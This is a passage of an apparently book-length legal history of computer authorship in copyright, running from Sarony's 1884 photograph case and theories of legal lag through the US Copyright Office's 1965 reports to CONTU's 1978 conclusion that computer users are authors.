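# How copyright institutions have judged computer authorship since the 1960s, and what the record shows about legal lag on AI

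## What copyright asks of an author, and what it means for law to lag

When a computer program produces a picture or a tune, one person may want to sell it and another may want to copy it. Whether the first can stop the second depends on copyright, the exclusive right to copy, publish and sell a work, which requires an author. If the program's user counts as the author, the user normally owns the copyright. If nobody does, anyone may copy and sell the work. The US Copyright Office raised the question of who the author is in 1965. Commissions, legislatures, courts and copyright offices in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and India, along with several international bodies, have since considered it, some more than once. Because their answers are dated and give reasons, we can use them to check the common belief that law always lags behind technology.

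### Author, originality, fixation, registration

Copyright covers expression, such as the words of a novel, the notes of a song, or the lines and colours of a picture, but not the ideas behind it. Two painters may paint the same harbour at sunset, provided neither copies the other's canvas.

The author is the person who creates the expression, and usually the first owner of the right. A work must also be original. US law requires a small amount of creativity, and labour alone is not enough, so an alphabetical list of telephone subscribers fails the test however long it took to compile. European Union law, and now UK law, requires the work to be the "author's own intellectual creation", a phrase that seems to presuppose somebody with an intellect.

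Fixation means recording the work in some lasting form, such as paper, film or a computer file. US federal law requires it, so an improvised piano tune that nobody records gets no federal copyright. Machine output nearly always meets this requirement, because the program produces a file when it runs.

The US Copyright Office registers a claim after an examiner reviews it. Copyright exists without registration, but the owner of an American work generally has to apply to register it before suing for infringement. US officials have therefore dealt with machine-made works mainly through individual applications. The United Kingdom has no copyright register, and British officials have dealt with such works mainly when considering what the statute should contain.

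None of these rules explicitly requires the author to be human. Judges and officials have read into the word "author" a human authorship requirement, which means that copyright protects a work only if a human being created its expression. They most often start from a case about photography.

### The photograph of Oscar Wilde

Around January 1882, the New York photographer Napoleon Sarony posed Oscar Wilde for a photograph in his studio. The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company then produced 85,000 copies of the photograph for sale, and Sarony sued. The copyright statute already protected photographs, so the company challenged that protection as unconstitutional. The US Constitution lets Congress grant "authors" exclusive rights to their "writings", and the company argued that a photograph is neither a writing nor the production of an author.

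The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884) used history to interpret "writings". Congress had protected maps and charts in 1790 and prints in 1802, and many of the men who passed the 1790 act had helped frame the Constitution, so they plainly had not meant only handwriting. Justice Miller supposed that the 1802 act omitted photographs because photography did not yet exist. He used a dictionary definition of "author", "he to whom anything owes its origin".

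The company's other argument was harder to answer. It said that a photograph is a mechanical transfer to a plate of whatever stands in front of the lens. Inventors might deserve patents for the chemicals and the apparatus, it argued, but the rest is manual operation, with no room for originality. Miller replied narrowly, allowing that this "may be true in regard to the ordinary production of a photograph" and writing that on that question "we decide nothing". Sarony won because the trial court had found that, for this one picture, he had posed Wilde, selected and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted, all from his own mental conception.

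Miller also had a procedural reason for insisting on proof. A patent applicant had to satisfy an official that the invention was new. A copyright claimant in 1884 only had to deposit two copies and a title page with the Librarian of Congress, so no one checked for originality until there was a lawsuit.

The U.S. Supreme Court drew support from an English appeal of the previous year, *Nottage v. Jackson*, about a group portrait of the Australian cricketers. The owners of a London studio had arranged the sitting and sent an employee to take the negative. They described themselves as the authors and lost. The author was the employee, because he came nearest to being what one judge called the "effective cause" of the picture. Unlike the court in Sarony's case, the English court had to decide which of several people is the author when one organised and paid for the work and another made it.

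Photography became the standard comparison for computers partly because both sides can use it. Those who think a program's user is the author of its output can point out that a machine formed the image of Wilde and Sarony still won. Skeptics can reply that the court credited Sarony only for choices he made himself, before or around the exposure, and expressly left the casual snapshot undecided. The dispute is then about a factual question, how much of the finished expression follows from what the user decided. A portrait photographer decides a great deal of it, a person who presses a key and receives a finished tune decides very little, and most real cases lie somewhere between.

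### Who owns the tune

Three answers recur. The first, the tool view, treats a computer as an instrument like a camera or a typewriter, and its user as the author. This view needs no new law and fits most ordinary work on a computer, where a person writes the sentences and the software stores them. It becomes harder to defend as the program supplies more of the expression, because the user's claim then rests on having operated the machine, and Miller declined to rule on whether that is enough.

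A legislature can instead name an owner by creating a deemed author, a person whom a statute treats as the author although he or she did not create the expression. The best-known example is section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which treats whoever undertakes the arrangements necessary for creating a computer-generated work as its author. The London studio owners of 1883 might have fared better under such a rule. Similarly, US law has long treated an employer as the author of what employees write in the course of their jobs. But an employee is a human writer to whom a court can apply the originality test. With a computer-generated work, it is unclear whose creativity a court should look for, and "arrangements" could describe what the programmer, the user or the investor did.

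Another possibility is that nobody is the author, and anyone can copy the work from the day it appears. This follows directly from the human authorship requirement. Critics worry that people who spend money producing such works cannot stop others from reselling them. This outcome also gives sellers a reason to hide the program's role.

An institution can hold more than one of these positions at once. It may consider the user the author of an AI-assisted work, in which a person created the expression using AI as a tool, but hold that a picture the system produced on its own has no author. Much of the argument since 2022 has been over where to draw the line between these two kinds of work.

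### Theories of legal lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave the classic account of lag in 1922. He distinguished material culture, such as machines and factories, from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material conditions. He argued that in modern times material culture usually changes first and adaptive culture follows after a delay, sometimes of decades, which he called cultural lag.

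Ogburn's main example was compensation for industrial accidents in the United States. To estimate when the need for it arose, he had to work without early accident statistics. He took the three and a half million men whom the 1870 census counted in industrial occupations, applied a later death rate of about one per thousand, and got roughly 3,500 deaths a year. He thought that was enough to justify compensation laws by some point between 1850 and 1870. The laws themselves were easier to date, since no general state scheme was in force before 1910 and nearly all the heavily industrial states had one by the end of 1915. The lag was therefore about half a century. He also had to show that the old system, under which injured workers had to sue for negligence, had served people badly in the meantime, so he used surveys of those suits. In samples from New York and Pennsylvania, between a quarter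 and a third of the families of married men killed at work had received nothing.

Ogburn attributed the delay to obstacles such as state legislatures that met only every other year, and to the difference in class between the people who needed the change and those who would have to pay for it. A lack of ideas did not explain the delay, since Germany had a compensation scheme by 1884.

The starting date of a lag is the weak point because it depends on a judgment that an old rule had stopped working and that a better one was within reach. Ogburn conceded that in many of his other examples this was a matter of opinion. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the hypothesis and its reception, attributes the idea's long life to the fact that lag looked like an objective measurement and let social scientists appear impartial while they took sides.

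David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, was more interested in why acting early is so hard than in how long institutions take. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote the core of his 1980 "dilemma of control", which is that in a technology's early stages "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and once those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling also complain that people cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, much of which is about keeping decisions easy to reverse.

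Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everyone could see it, too much else depended on the car. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that the choice is rarely so stark, because foresight comes in degrees. A forecaster in 1990 could say much more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could have said about the petrol car. Croy adds that reversibility costs money, and that deciding how much of it to pay for takes some of the foresight that Collingridge rules out.

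Collingridge was writing about harmful technologies, not ownership rules, but his dilemma extends to them fairly easily. If it holds for copyright, the officials who considered computers in the 1960s should have been free to act but had little idea what was coming. Those who considered them in the 2020s should have had plenty of evidence but also faced industries already invested in a particular answer. Croy's objection suggests examining what the early officials could have known, since they may have had some evidence to go on.

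The phrase "pacing problem" is most closely associated with Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. The introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) summarises his chapter as arguing that computing power and biological knowledge have grown exponentially, while legislatures, regulatory agencies and courts have in recent decades become slower to react. One of his examples is a US air-quality statute in which Congress tied a set of requirements to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute obliged the environmental regulator to keep updating that standard. His remedies include expiry dates in statutes and compulsory periodic reviews. Marchant's account, unlike Ogburn's, implies that if institutions are slowing down, a copyright office should take longer to decide on computer authorship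 in the 2020s than it did in the 1960s.

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, thinks that picturing law and technology in a race is part of the problem, because it treats them as two objects, each at a measurable stage of progress. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she separates four complaints that people group together as lag. A new activity may need a special law. It may be unclear how an existing rule applies to the activity. A rule may cover too much or too little once the activity exists. Or the premise behind a rule may no longer be true.

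New technology often raises no legal problem. A car with electric windows is still a vehicle under traffic rules older than electric windows, and Bennett Moses recalls Oliver Wendell Holmes's joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a dispute over a butter churn because he found no law of churns. Some new techniques, however, make a legal category ambiguous. In vitro fertilisation allowed one woman to bear a child and another to be its genetic mother, so "mother" could mean either. Bennett Moses notes a similar ambiguity in "author" for computer-generated works. Legislators could not have drafted around such an ambiguity without foreseeing the technique, so on her account one can fairly accuse them of responding slowly without claiming that they drafted the original law badly.

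Her scheme matters for computer authorship because the four complaints call for different remedies. A court or copyright office can resolve uncertainty about who the author is with a ruling, but a rule that leaves out works its purpose would cover has to be amended. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further than Bennett Moses and argues that special legislation for new technology is usually a mistake, because it tends to be brittle and to protect established firms, while the general tools of the common law are already adequate. Britain passed a special provision in 1988 and America has relied on the single word "author", so comparing the two offers a rough test of that argument.

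### Counting the years

"Lag" can refer to any of three intervals. Recognition lag is the time from the first real instance of a problem to an institution's written acknowledgement of it. Decision lag is the time from that acknowledgement to a stated position or rule. Revision lag is the time from that position or rule to a change in it, or to a formal proposal for one.

Suppose a program composes its first saleable tune in 2000. The country's copyright office mentions such tunes in its annual report for 2006, announces in 2009 that they have no author, and proposes in 2029 to give them one. The recognition lag is six years, the decision lag is three, and the revision lag is twenty. Reporting only the total delay of twenty-nine years would leave out most of what happened, including that the office took only three years to decide once it had noticed the problem.

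The first of these dates is the least certain because someone has to choose what counts as a real instance, a problem that also troubled Ogburn. A laboratory curiosity that nobody wanted to copy is a weaker candidate than a tune on sale. The later dates are firmer because they come from documents. If an institution studies a question but never states a position, the decision lag has no end, and putting a number on it would be wrong.

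Revision lag needs the most care, because a long lag can have two quite different explanations that the dates don't distinguish. Suppose the office had made no proposal in 2029 and its 2009 rule still stood. It might have reopened the question in 2018, heard from composers and software firms, and concluded that the rule was still right, or it might never have looked again. Ogburn warned that a proposed improvement does not prove a lag, since some proposals are bad, and an office that rejects a bad proposal has not fallen behind.

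To tell lag from consistency, one has to look at the office's reasons. Suppose the office had written in 2009 that tunes of this kind have no author because no program can produce one that listeners would pay for. Better machines could make that claim false, and if the office kept repeating it afterwards, it would be fair to say that it lagged. Suppose it had written instead that copyright exists to encourage and reward people. One can disagree with that, but no advance in software refutes it, and an office that gives the same answer for fifty years for that reason may simply be consistent.

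## The US Copyright Office meets its first computer-made works, 1956 to 1973

### "Push Button Bertha"

In July 1956, a Los Angeles television station broadcast a love song addressed to a computer. Jack Owens had written the words and sang them on air. A Datatron 205, a computer that filled a room, generated the tune. Two engineers, Martin Klein and Douglas Bolitho, had programmed it to generate thousands of popular melodies.

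Klein and Bolitho had gone through the year's hundred most popular songs looking for patterns. They found that a song had between 35 and 60 notes, and that after five steps in one direction the melody changed direction. They combined three rules of this kind with three traditional ones, such as a limit on the size of a leap. The program read random digits, each standing for a note, tested every note against the rules, and kept those that passed until it had a complete tune. Guerrieri's *Automation Divine* treats the song largely as advertising. The Burroughs Corporation had bought the Datatron's maker that same month, and Klein, who presented the television programme, wanted new technology to show. The song was the only one of the program's tunes that the public heard.

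According to Bridy (2016), in *The Evolution of Authorship*, the Copyright Office refused to register the song because nobody had tried to register machine-written music before. Hedrick, in a law-journal article defending human claims to AI output, gives a partly different reason: no human had created the song, and there was no precedent for a claim by a non-human author. The difference matters because an objection based on novelty would no longer have applied to a second application, while the lack of a human author could justify refusals indefinitely.

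The evidence does not settle which version is right. Bridy's text is a published talk and cites no letter or file for the refusal, and Guerrieri's history of the song does not mention one. Officials wrote in 1965 that they had "in past years" received an application for a musical composition created by computer, but they did not give its title or say whether they registered it. It therefore seems fairly certain that an application was made and plausible that the Office refused it, but the reason is uncertain. It is also unclear how the Office treated Owens's lyrics, which undisputedly had a human author.

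### Programs come first

In 1964 the Copyright Office decided a related question, whether to register computer programs themselves, as distinct from their output. Nobody doubted that people had written the programs, but officials were unsure whether instructions for a computer were the "writing of an author" in the legal sense, and whether a punched card or magnetic tape was a "copy" that the Office could accept.

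Mostly IP History's *Fifty-Five Years of Software Copyright* (2019) dates the first known attempt to register a program to 1961, when North American Aviation, whose rocket division had employed Klein, submitted one on tape. In April 1964 John Banzhaf, a law student at Columbia, sent in two short programs, one of them printed in a student newspaper. On 19 May the Office announced that it would register programs. Officials admitted that the law was doubtful on both authorship and what counted as a copy, but they thought that writing most programs involved "gathering, choosing, rejecting, editing, and arranging material", and that enough of this could amount to original authorship. They required a copy that people could read.

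They were following the rule of doubt, under which examiners registered a claim if a court might reasonably uphold it, even when they thought it invalid themselves. Mostly IP History's *Registering Generative AI Works for Copyright Under the Rule of Doubt* (2024) traces the practice to 1911, when the Office registered piano rolls as musical arrangements two years after Congress had declined to protect them. The rule made sense while owners could not sue without a registration, because a refusal could keep a disputed claim out of court. An artist with a computer-made picture could therefore expect some leniency if the claim was not defective on its face.

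### How Noll registered a computer picture

In the summer of 1962, A. Michael Noll began programming an IBM mainframe at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey to draw abstract patterns. In 1963 he produced a jagged line he called *Gaussian-Quadratic*. The program calculated the horizontal positions from random numbers and the vertical positions from a quadratic equation. When the vertical values passed 1023, the highest the plotter could take, they started again from the bottom. Noll had not planned this, but he thought it added to the picture's Cubist look. He could generate many versions of a pattern and choose the ones he liked. His managers asked him not to call the patterns art.

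The Howard Wise Gallery exhibited Noll's *Gaussian-Quadratic* (1963) in April 1965, and a Bell Labs lawyer then suggested registering it. According to Noll's account, dated November 2025, the Copyright Office raised two objections.

Noll had mentioned in his letter that the picture was computer art. The Office replied that it could register only works by humans, not machines. Noll answered that a computer program combining mathematics with randomness had created the picture. The Office then objected that it could not register randomness. Noll explained that a program had also calculated the "randomness", which only appeared random to humans. The Office accepted the picture, and he thinks it may have been the first piece of digital computer art ever registered.

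Taken literally, Noll's first answer conceded the objection, since he named a program as the creator. His second was stronger, because a program of this kind produces its "random" numbers by applying a formula to a starting value, and the same starting value always gives the same series. On that view, chance contributed nothing, and every line followed from instructions that Noll had written. He does not say whether the examiners reasoned this way or simply gave him the benefit of the doubt. He could also have argued from his own choices, as Sarony did, since he had picked this version because he liked how it looked, but he does not report telling the Office so. A sceptical examiner could have replied that Noll had never intended the falling lines.

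Noll wrote this account sixty years after the event and quotes none of the letters, so it is not a reliable source for the exact wording of the objections. But their substance is consistent with what officials were writing at the time.

### Two paragraphs in an internal report

Barbara Ringer headed the Examining Division, which reviewed every application. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Annual Report of the Examining Division* (1965) is mostly about overwork. In the ten years to 30 June 1965, registrations had risen by about 30 per cent and budgeted positions by 8.5 per cent. The division had 63 positions for almost 294,000 registrations that year, or more than 4,600 per position.

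Sixteen of those registrations were for computer programs, about one in 18,000, and twelve of them came in the last three months of the year. One applicant sent a program on magnetic tape and warned that a full print-out would be about twelve feet high, so the Office accepted extracts from the beginning, middle and end instead.

The officials did not count the works that computers had made, which were a separate and probably even smaller group. Two paragraphs headed "Authorship by computer" listed the earlier musical composition, along with claims that year for an abstract drawing and "compilations of various kinds". The drawing may have been Noll's, if he applied within weeks of the gallery show, but the officials named no one. Compilations were an awkward case because the usual reason for protecting them is that somebody selected and arranged the contents, and computers were already good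 at sorting.

The officials expected more computer-made works. They also predicted that many applications would not show the true authorship, and that the Office would register works it would have refused had it known the facts. Examiners worked from a form and a deposited copy, and a tune on manuscript paper looks the same whether a songwriter or a Datatron chose the notes. According to Noll, the Office knew how he had made his picture because his letter mentioned it. An applicant who left that out might have registered the work without trouble.

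Something close to the 1965 prediction did happen. Clifford reports in *Intellectual Property in the Era of the Creative Computer Program* that the creator of one such program registered a series of its musical compositions with himself as the author. This was not necessarily dishonest, since the form was accurate if the program is viewed as a tool. The prediction covered both applicants who conceal the machine and those who see no reason to mention it. In 2023, the Office cancelled a registration after learning that an AI system had made the images.

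The officials rejected a blanket ban on registering works produced with a computer. They pointed out that a typewriter is a machine too, and using one does not make a manuscript uncopyrightable. The comparison shows that using a machine does not by itself defeat a copyright claim. But a typist chooses every word, whereas Klein and Bolitho's program picked the notes. The officials did not rest their case on this comparison, and went on to what they called the crucial question.

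### What an examiner had to find out

They wrote that an examiner had to know whether a work was "one of human authorship with the computer merely being the instrument", or something "conceived and executed not by man but by a machine". Abraham Kaminstein, who ran the Office as Register of Copyrights, published a longer version in his annual report for the year. He listed computer authorship, the registration of programs and the automation of the Office as three major problems that computers had brought.

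Kaminstein's wording, which Bridy quotes, is more cautious. He distinguished a work "basically" of human authorship, with the computer as an "assisting instrument", from one in which a machine had "actually" conceived and executed the "traditional elements of authorship". He listed those elements as literary, artistic or musical expression, or "selection, arrangement, etc."

The additions changed the examiner's task, which in the internal version was to classify the creation as a whole. Kaminstein's "basically" allowed for differences of degree, and his list let an examiner ask who was responsible for each part of a work. The references to selection and arrangement also resembled the 1964 announcement on programs. Officials were using much the same test of authorship for the text a programmer wrote and for the program's output.

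Under either version of the question, an examiner needed facts that a deposited copy could not show. For "Push Button Bertha", those facts were that Klein and Bolitho set the song's length and form, that random digits supplied the individual notes, and that someone chose this tune from many. Under the internal version, the melody looks like a machine's work. Kaminstein's version gives no clear answer, because a person made the selection, a machine produced the musical expression, and he did not say which should prevail.

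Both versions also joined "conceived" to "executed", as though the same party always did both. Sarony conceived the portrait of Wilde, and a camera executed it. Noll conceived a method for making pictures but could not have predicted where each line would fall. A person who thinks of the idea and leaves the details to a machine does not fit easily into either alternative.

Bridy describes the Office in 1965 as at a loss, but the internal report gives a calmer impression. Officials knew what they needed to find out but lacked a reliable way to do so. The obvious remedy was to ask applicants. The division was revising its application forms that year, with the most important changes made to the music form, but the officials did not mention adding a question about computers.

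By 1978, when an applicant had composed music with a computer, examiners requested specific information about the authorship and registered the music only if the applicant had exercised "sufficient control" over its production. This practice is described in a footnote to the *Final Report* of the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works, which Congress set up in 1974. Control is a more workable test than the 1965 question, because it can be a matter of degree and does not require the examiner to decide whether a machine "conceived" anything. The commissioners thought the 1965 question might have come from a fear that computers would soon create works independently, but examiners in 1965 already had to answer it for applications they had received.

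### Chance music, law journals and a manual

The following year, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Sixty-Ninth Annual Report of the Register of Copyrights* (1966) included a passage on problems of registrability. The passage covered programs, of which the Office had now registered 36 in a year, and "aleatory music", but did not return to computer authorship. Composers of aleatory music gave performers general instructions, and any pitch or rhythm in the resulting sounds was accidental. Some people thought it a hoax and others a major art form. Officials doubted whether some of these pieces were the "writing of an author", the phrase they had used about programs.

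This difficulty arose without a computer, and the composers were plainly human. It supports Noll's recollection that the Office objected to randomness as well as to machines. It also suggests that the officials had two worries that are easy to confuse. One was that no human had made the work, and the other was that a human had started the process but had not determined enough of the result. Noll's explanation of calculated randomness addressed the second worry better than the first.

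Lawyers and scholars soon took up the subject. *Can a computer be an author or an inventor?* (Milde, 1969), published in the Patent Office Society's journal, addressed both copyright and patents, which require an inventor. *Creativity, computers and copyright* (McCartan, 1969) appeared in a journal for scholars who used computers in the humanities. Hedrick reviews more than fifty years of debate and finds that the arguments for each possible owner have remained essentially unchanged since the beginning of the computer age. If she is right, officials did not lack alternatives to consider.

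The Office stated its position in its examining manual, the *Compendium of Copyright Office Practices*. Bridy quotes the 1973 text, which ruled out copyright for works that did not "owe their origin to a human agent". The wording recalls the dictionary definition of an author in Sarony's case, but the manual made explicit that the originator had to be human. The rule may have been written down up to six years earlier, since a version of the manual dates from 1967, but the sentence is securely dated only to 1973.

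If the song counts as the first real instance, the recognition lag was nine years, from the song in 1956 to the reports of 1965. If the Office did answer Klein and Bolitho with a written refusal, the lag was much shorter, perhaps only months. The decision lag was at most eight years, from 1965 to 1973. But Noll remembers the Office telling him in 1965 that only humans' works qualified. If so, examiners were applying the rule before it appeared in the manual, and much of the eight years may be the time the Office took to write down an existing practice.

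### What officials foresaw in 1965

The Office was free to act, as Collingridge's dilemma of control predicts for a young technology. It was already rewriting the whole copyright statute and had sent Congress a draft bill in July 1964. Congress received a new version in February 1965. No industry depended on how the Office ruled on computer authorship. Klein and Bolitho had wanted publicity, and Noll gave prints to colleagues who came by his office.

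The officials were less ignorant than Collingridge's account would suggest. From one tune, one drawing and a few compilations, they worked out that such works would multiply, that using a computer could not in itself disqualify a work, and that applicants would often not mention the computer. The prediction about applicants was the most impressive, because it rested on what the officials knew about their own procedures rather than on a guess about how good computers would become. Their case fits Croy's objection to Collingridge that foresight comes in degrees.

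They did not estimate how fast the numbers would grow, and nothing in the two paragraphs suggests that they imagined the public ordering finished pictures from a system somebody else had built. In their examples, the people who wrote the program also ran it. Perhaps for that reason, they asked whether the author was a person or a machine, but not whether it was the programmer or the user when those were different people. English judges had faced a version of that second question in 1883, in a case over a photograph of the Australian cricketers.

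The Office also had little experience with computers. It did not make real use of one until the following fiscal year, when it indexed the 1,930 printed pages of House testimony on the copyright bill. Congress passed the revised statute in 1976 without defining "author."

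## CONTU decides in 1978 that computers raise no authorship problem

By the time Congress passed the 1976 act, it had referred the hardest questions about computers to an advisory body, the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), including who, if anyone, is the author of a work made with a computer. On 31 July 1978, CONTU concluded that the computer contributes no authorship, that the author is the person who uses it, and that Congress did not need to act. The commissioners reached this answer in under three years, but appointing them had taken eight years, for reasons that had almost nothing to do with authorship.

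### A quarrel about storage

CONTU grew out of a dispute over putting copyrighted works into computers. According to CONTU's legislative history, copyright owners argued in the mid-1960s that one electronic copy of a book could ruin the market for printed copies, so they wanted control over a work when it was entered into a computer. Advocates of computer use wanted to store works freely and were willing to pay for output. In March 1967 the House Judiciary Committee largely sided with the owners but warned against legislating too early about an "exploding technology". The House passed its copyright revision bill a month later.

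Donald Hornig, director of the White House's science office, then asked Senator John McClellan, who chaired the copyright subcommittee, to hold the bill back until federal agencies had finished their own study. Some experts told McClellan's staff that it was virtually impossible to predict where the technology was going. On 25 July the staff met about 150 representatives of authors, publishers, librarians, educators, computer manufacturers and government agencies, who unanimously supported a study commission. On 2 August McClellan introduced a bill to create one. At a lawyers' symposium that month, Horty (1967) said in *A Third Area* that he did not generally favour commissions but would grasp at this one as "the best straw that seems to be available".

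The parties were less unanimous than they appeared. Thomas Brennan, the subcommittee's counsel, described the disputes on the same panel as Horty. Some computer users and educational associations wanted nonprofit users to be free from copyright liability while the commission sat. Dan Lacy of the American Book Publishers Council wrote to Brennan that publishers would oppose the bill if it contained such a moratorium, and McClellan left it out. The copyright owners wanted almost all the commission's members to be owners and users, while educators, librarians and government agencies wanted most of the members to represent the public.

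The Senate passed the bill in October 1967, but the House did not take it up. McClellan then attached the commission to the general revision bill, along with a clause freezing the law on computer uses in the meantime. The revision bill stalled for years. In November 1974 testimony to a House subcommittee, printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *S. 3976* (1975), Barbara Ringer, who had become Register of Copyrights, blamed a dispute over cable television for the delay. By then McClellan had moved the commission into a shorter bill, which Ringer supported. She thought both sides had been voicing "fears rather than facts", and she admitted that in 1967 some people had not considered her Office objective enough to do the study.

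President Ford signed the bill on 31 December 1974. A White House memorandum to him (Cole 1974, in *Enrolled Bill S. 3976*) had listed the commission last, after a temporary extension of old copyrights and tougher penalties for record piracy. The issue of cable television had held up the commission for the seven years since 1967, so the delay does not show that Congress was struggling with computer authorship.

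### The clause on new works

The 1967 bill did not mention authorship. *Copyright Technology Commission*, a College & Research Libraries News notice of the bill's passage, lists two subjects for study: the use of copyrighted works in information systems and their reproduction by machines. By 1974 the drafters had added a third, the creation of "new works by the application or intervention of" those systems.

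It is not clear who asked for the addition. Ringer read the clause aloud to the House subcommittee in November 1974 but did not explain it, and spent her time on storage and photocopying. Even the commissioners wrote only that it "appears" to go back to questions from the mid-1960s, and they quoted Kaminstein's 1965 report as an example. That is plausible, since the Copyright Office had drafted the original commission bill, and Ringer had headed the division that raised the question in 1965. But no group of owners or users seems to have pressed for the clause, and nobody with money at stake was waiting for a particular answer when CONTU took up the question.

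### Thirteen commissioners and a small subcommittee

Ford appointed twelve commissioners in July 1975, four each from copyright owners, users of copyrighted works and the general public. The Librarian of Congress was the thirteenth. Stanley Fuld, a retired chief judge of New York, chaired the commission, and Melville Nimmer, a law professor in Los Angeles, was his deputy. The other members included Dan Lacy, who had opposed the moratorium, and the novelist John Hersey. None of the thirteen was a computer scientist, and they began with briefings from IBM and other companies.

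CONTU's *Charter of the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works* (1976) describes the commission's duties as "solely advisory" and estimates its costs for fiscal year 1977 at $564,000. In *Testimony of Arthur J. Levine Before the House of Representatives*, CONTU's former executive director counted some 23 meetings and hearings and more than 100 witnesses.

Fuld assigned the issue of computer-created works to a subcommittee of four: William Dix, a retired Princeton librarian; Rhoda Karpatkin, the head of Consumers Union; Arthur Miller, a Harvard law professor; and Hershel Sarbin, a magazine publisher. Their questions were still open when CONTU's senior attorney, Keplinger (1977), wrote *Computer Intellectual Property Claims*. He asked how much human creativity the law should require, and whether the author is the programmer, the compiler of the data or the machine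 operator. He expected the subcommittee to circulate a report as a basis for hearings.

The record of those hearings is thin. The meeting summaries in Mostly IP History's *Transcribed Proceedings of CONTU* mention discussions of a New Works report in November 1976 and April 1978 but name no witness who testified about it. According to CONTU's own history, industry representatives had briefed the commissioners on how people create works with computers, and some of the later witnesses addressed the subject. Even so, the commissioners gave it far less attention than software, for which they held repeated hearings and commissioned a survey of the industry.

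### The argument and its gaps

The chapter on new works takes up about three printed pages. The commissioners began with the worry that computers might soon create works independently. They wrote that this had not happened, and that someone had suggested to them it was "too speculative to consider at this time". They saw "no reasonable basis for considering that a computer in any way contributes authorship". They considered a computer, like a camera or a typewriter, an "inert instrument" that worked only when a human activated it, directly or indirectly, and then did only what that human directed.

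This was a fair description of most computing in 1978, since somebody had written every program and somebody had started it. But people did not always decide what the result would look or sound like. Nobody had chosen the individual notes of "Push Button Bertha", and Noll had not planned his falling lines.

The word "indirectly" makes the claim very hard to refute. A machine that composed unattended for a year would still satisfy it, because somebody had once switched the machine on. Every computer would pass such a test, so passing it does not show who created the expression. If the claim instead requires a person to direct the details, programs from 1956 and 1963 had already failed the test. The comparison with a camera does not help much either, since Sarony's own choices won him the case.

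The commissioners then gave examples: an artist might use a computer to fill in the frames of an animated sequence, an economist might use one to turn raw data into a forecast, and a program might select a series of notes and arrange them into a composition. The commissioners traced every such work to its data, its program and some "direct discretionary intervention" by a person.

The animator is an easy case because the computer saves labour on a sequence the artist has already designed. The economist chooses the data and probably the method. In the musical example, however, the program selects and arranges, activities that Kaminstein had listed in 1965 as elements of authorship, and the human may only start the program. A list of everything that goes into a work does not show how much each input contributed, and the commissioners did not explain what discretion the person at the machine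 has over the tune.

Their argument about originality was stronger. The standard was already low, and they illustrated it with a 1951 appeal, *Alfred Bell v. Catalda*, in which Judge Jerome Frank required only something recognisably the author's own. A court had even found enough originality in the layout of an answer sheet for an optical scanner. The statement "2 + 2 = 4" would not be original enough whether a person wrote it with a pencil or a computer printed it. They concluded that a work qualified if there was "at least minimal human creative effort at the time the work is produced".

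This standard, unlike the claim about inert instruments, can give different results for different works, however advanced the machine. It also implies that a work made without human creative effort has no copyright. The commissioners did not state this conclusion explicitly, perhaps because they doubted such a work would ever come up.

The phrase "at the time" causes the difficulty, because the creative effort in a composing program may all have come months earlier, when somebody wrote it. Someone who later runs the program unchanged may add none. The commissioners also did not say whether choosing one result from many is enough creative effort. They could have drawn on Frank's opinion, but did not. He had suggested that a copyist could adopt as his own a variation he made by accident, because of bad eyesight or a start at a clap of thunder. By that reasoning, Noll could have claimed his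 falling lines simply because he saw them and kept them.

The commissioners said the author was obviously "one who employs the computer". If several employees prepared a statistical table, their employer would be the author under the ordinary rule for works made for hire. Members of a voluntary team could be joint authors. These answers suited an office or laboratory where the people who ran the program worked for the organisation that wanted the table, but they were less helpful for a user who had borrowed a program from a stranger.

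CONTU claimed that the Copyright Office was already following this approach. But the Office's "sufficient control" test for computer music would have excluded some people who used a computer, so its practice was stricter than CONTU's formula. The commissioners also cited Britain's Whitford Committee, whose similar conclusions they described as "rather summary".

Finally, the commissioners distinguished the author of the output from the owners of the program and the data, comparing them to a translator and a novelist. The translator may need the novelist's permission, and without it may be unable to secure a copyright in the translation, but the novelist does not become the translation's author. Similarly, using a program or database unlawfully might weaken the user's claim without making the owner the author.

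The comparison works well for a statistics package, which contributes calculations but little expression. It also prevents the maker of a general-purpose program from claiming every table its customers produce. But a translator chooses every word of the translation, while a person who runs a composing program may choose none of the notes. If the program contains whole musical phrases that the programmer wrote, the tune will contain the programmer's expression. CONTU's own database subcommittee had seen part of this problem. Keplinger reported that the subcommittee had suggested that the owner of a copyrighted database has a legitimate interest in works others derive from it.

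### A tune that nobody predicted

The steps no longer go together when one person writes the program and another runs it. Suppose a composer in 1978 writes a program that picks notes at random within certain rules and lends it to a friend. The friend types a command, and the program produces a pleasant tune that neither of them could have predicted.

Under CONTU's rule that the author is whoever employs the computer, the friend who ran the program is the author. Under its standard of minimal creative effort, the friend is not, because typing a command is not creative. The composer made creative choices when writing the program, but by CONTU's translation analogy, writing a program is separate from writing its output, so those choices don't make the composer the author either. CONTU's reasoning therefore leads to two answers, that the friend is the author and that nobody is.

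If the friend runs the program fifty times and keeps the best tune, the case for authorship improves, though how much depends on whether selection is enough to make someone an author. If the friend also rewrites the ending, the friend has clearly authored the new ending, but not necessarily the rest. CONTU's analysis gives little guidance on dividing a work this way, because it treats the finished work as a whole with one kind of author.

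The commissioners could have seen this problem in existing technology. Their footnotes on computer music cite Hiller and Isaacson's *Experimental Music*, a 1959 book about composing with a computer, and a 1970 article on registering aleatory music. The commissioners used these works to illustrate what computers could do, but did not apply their own argument to them.

### What the experts said

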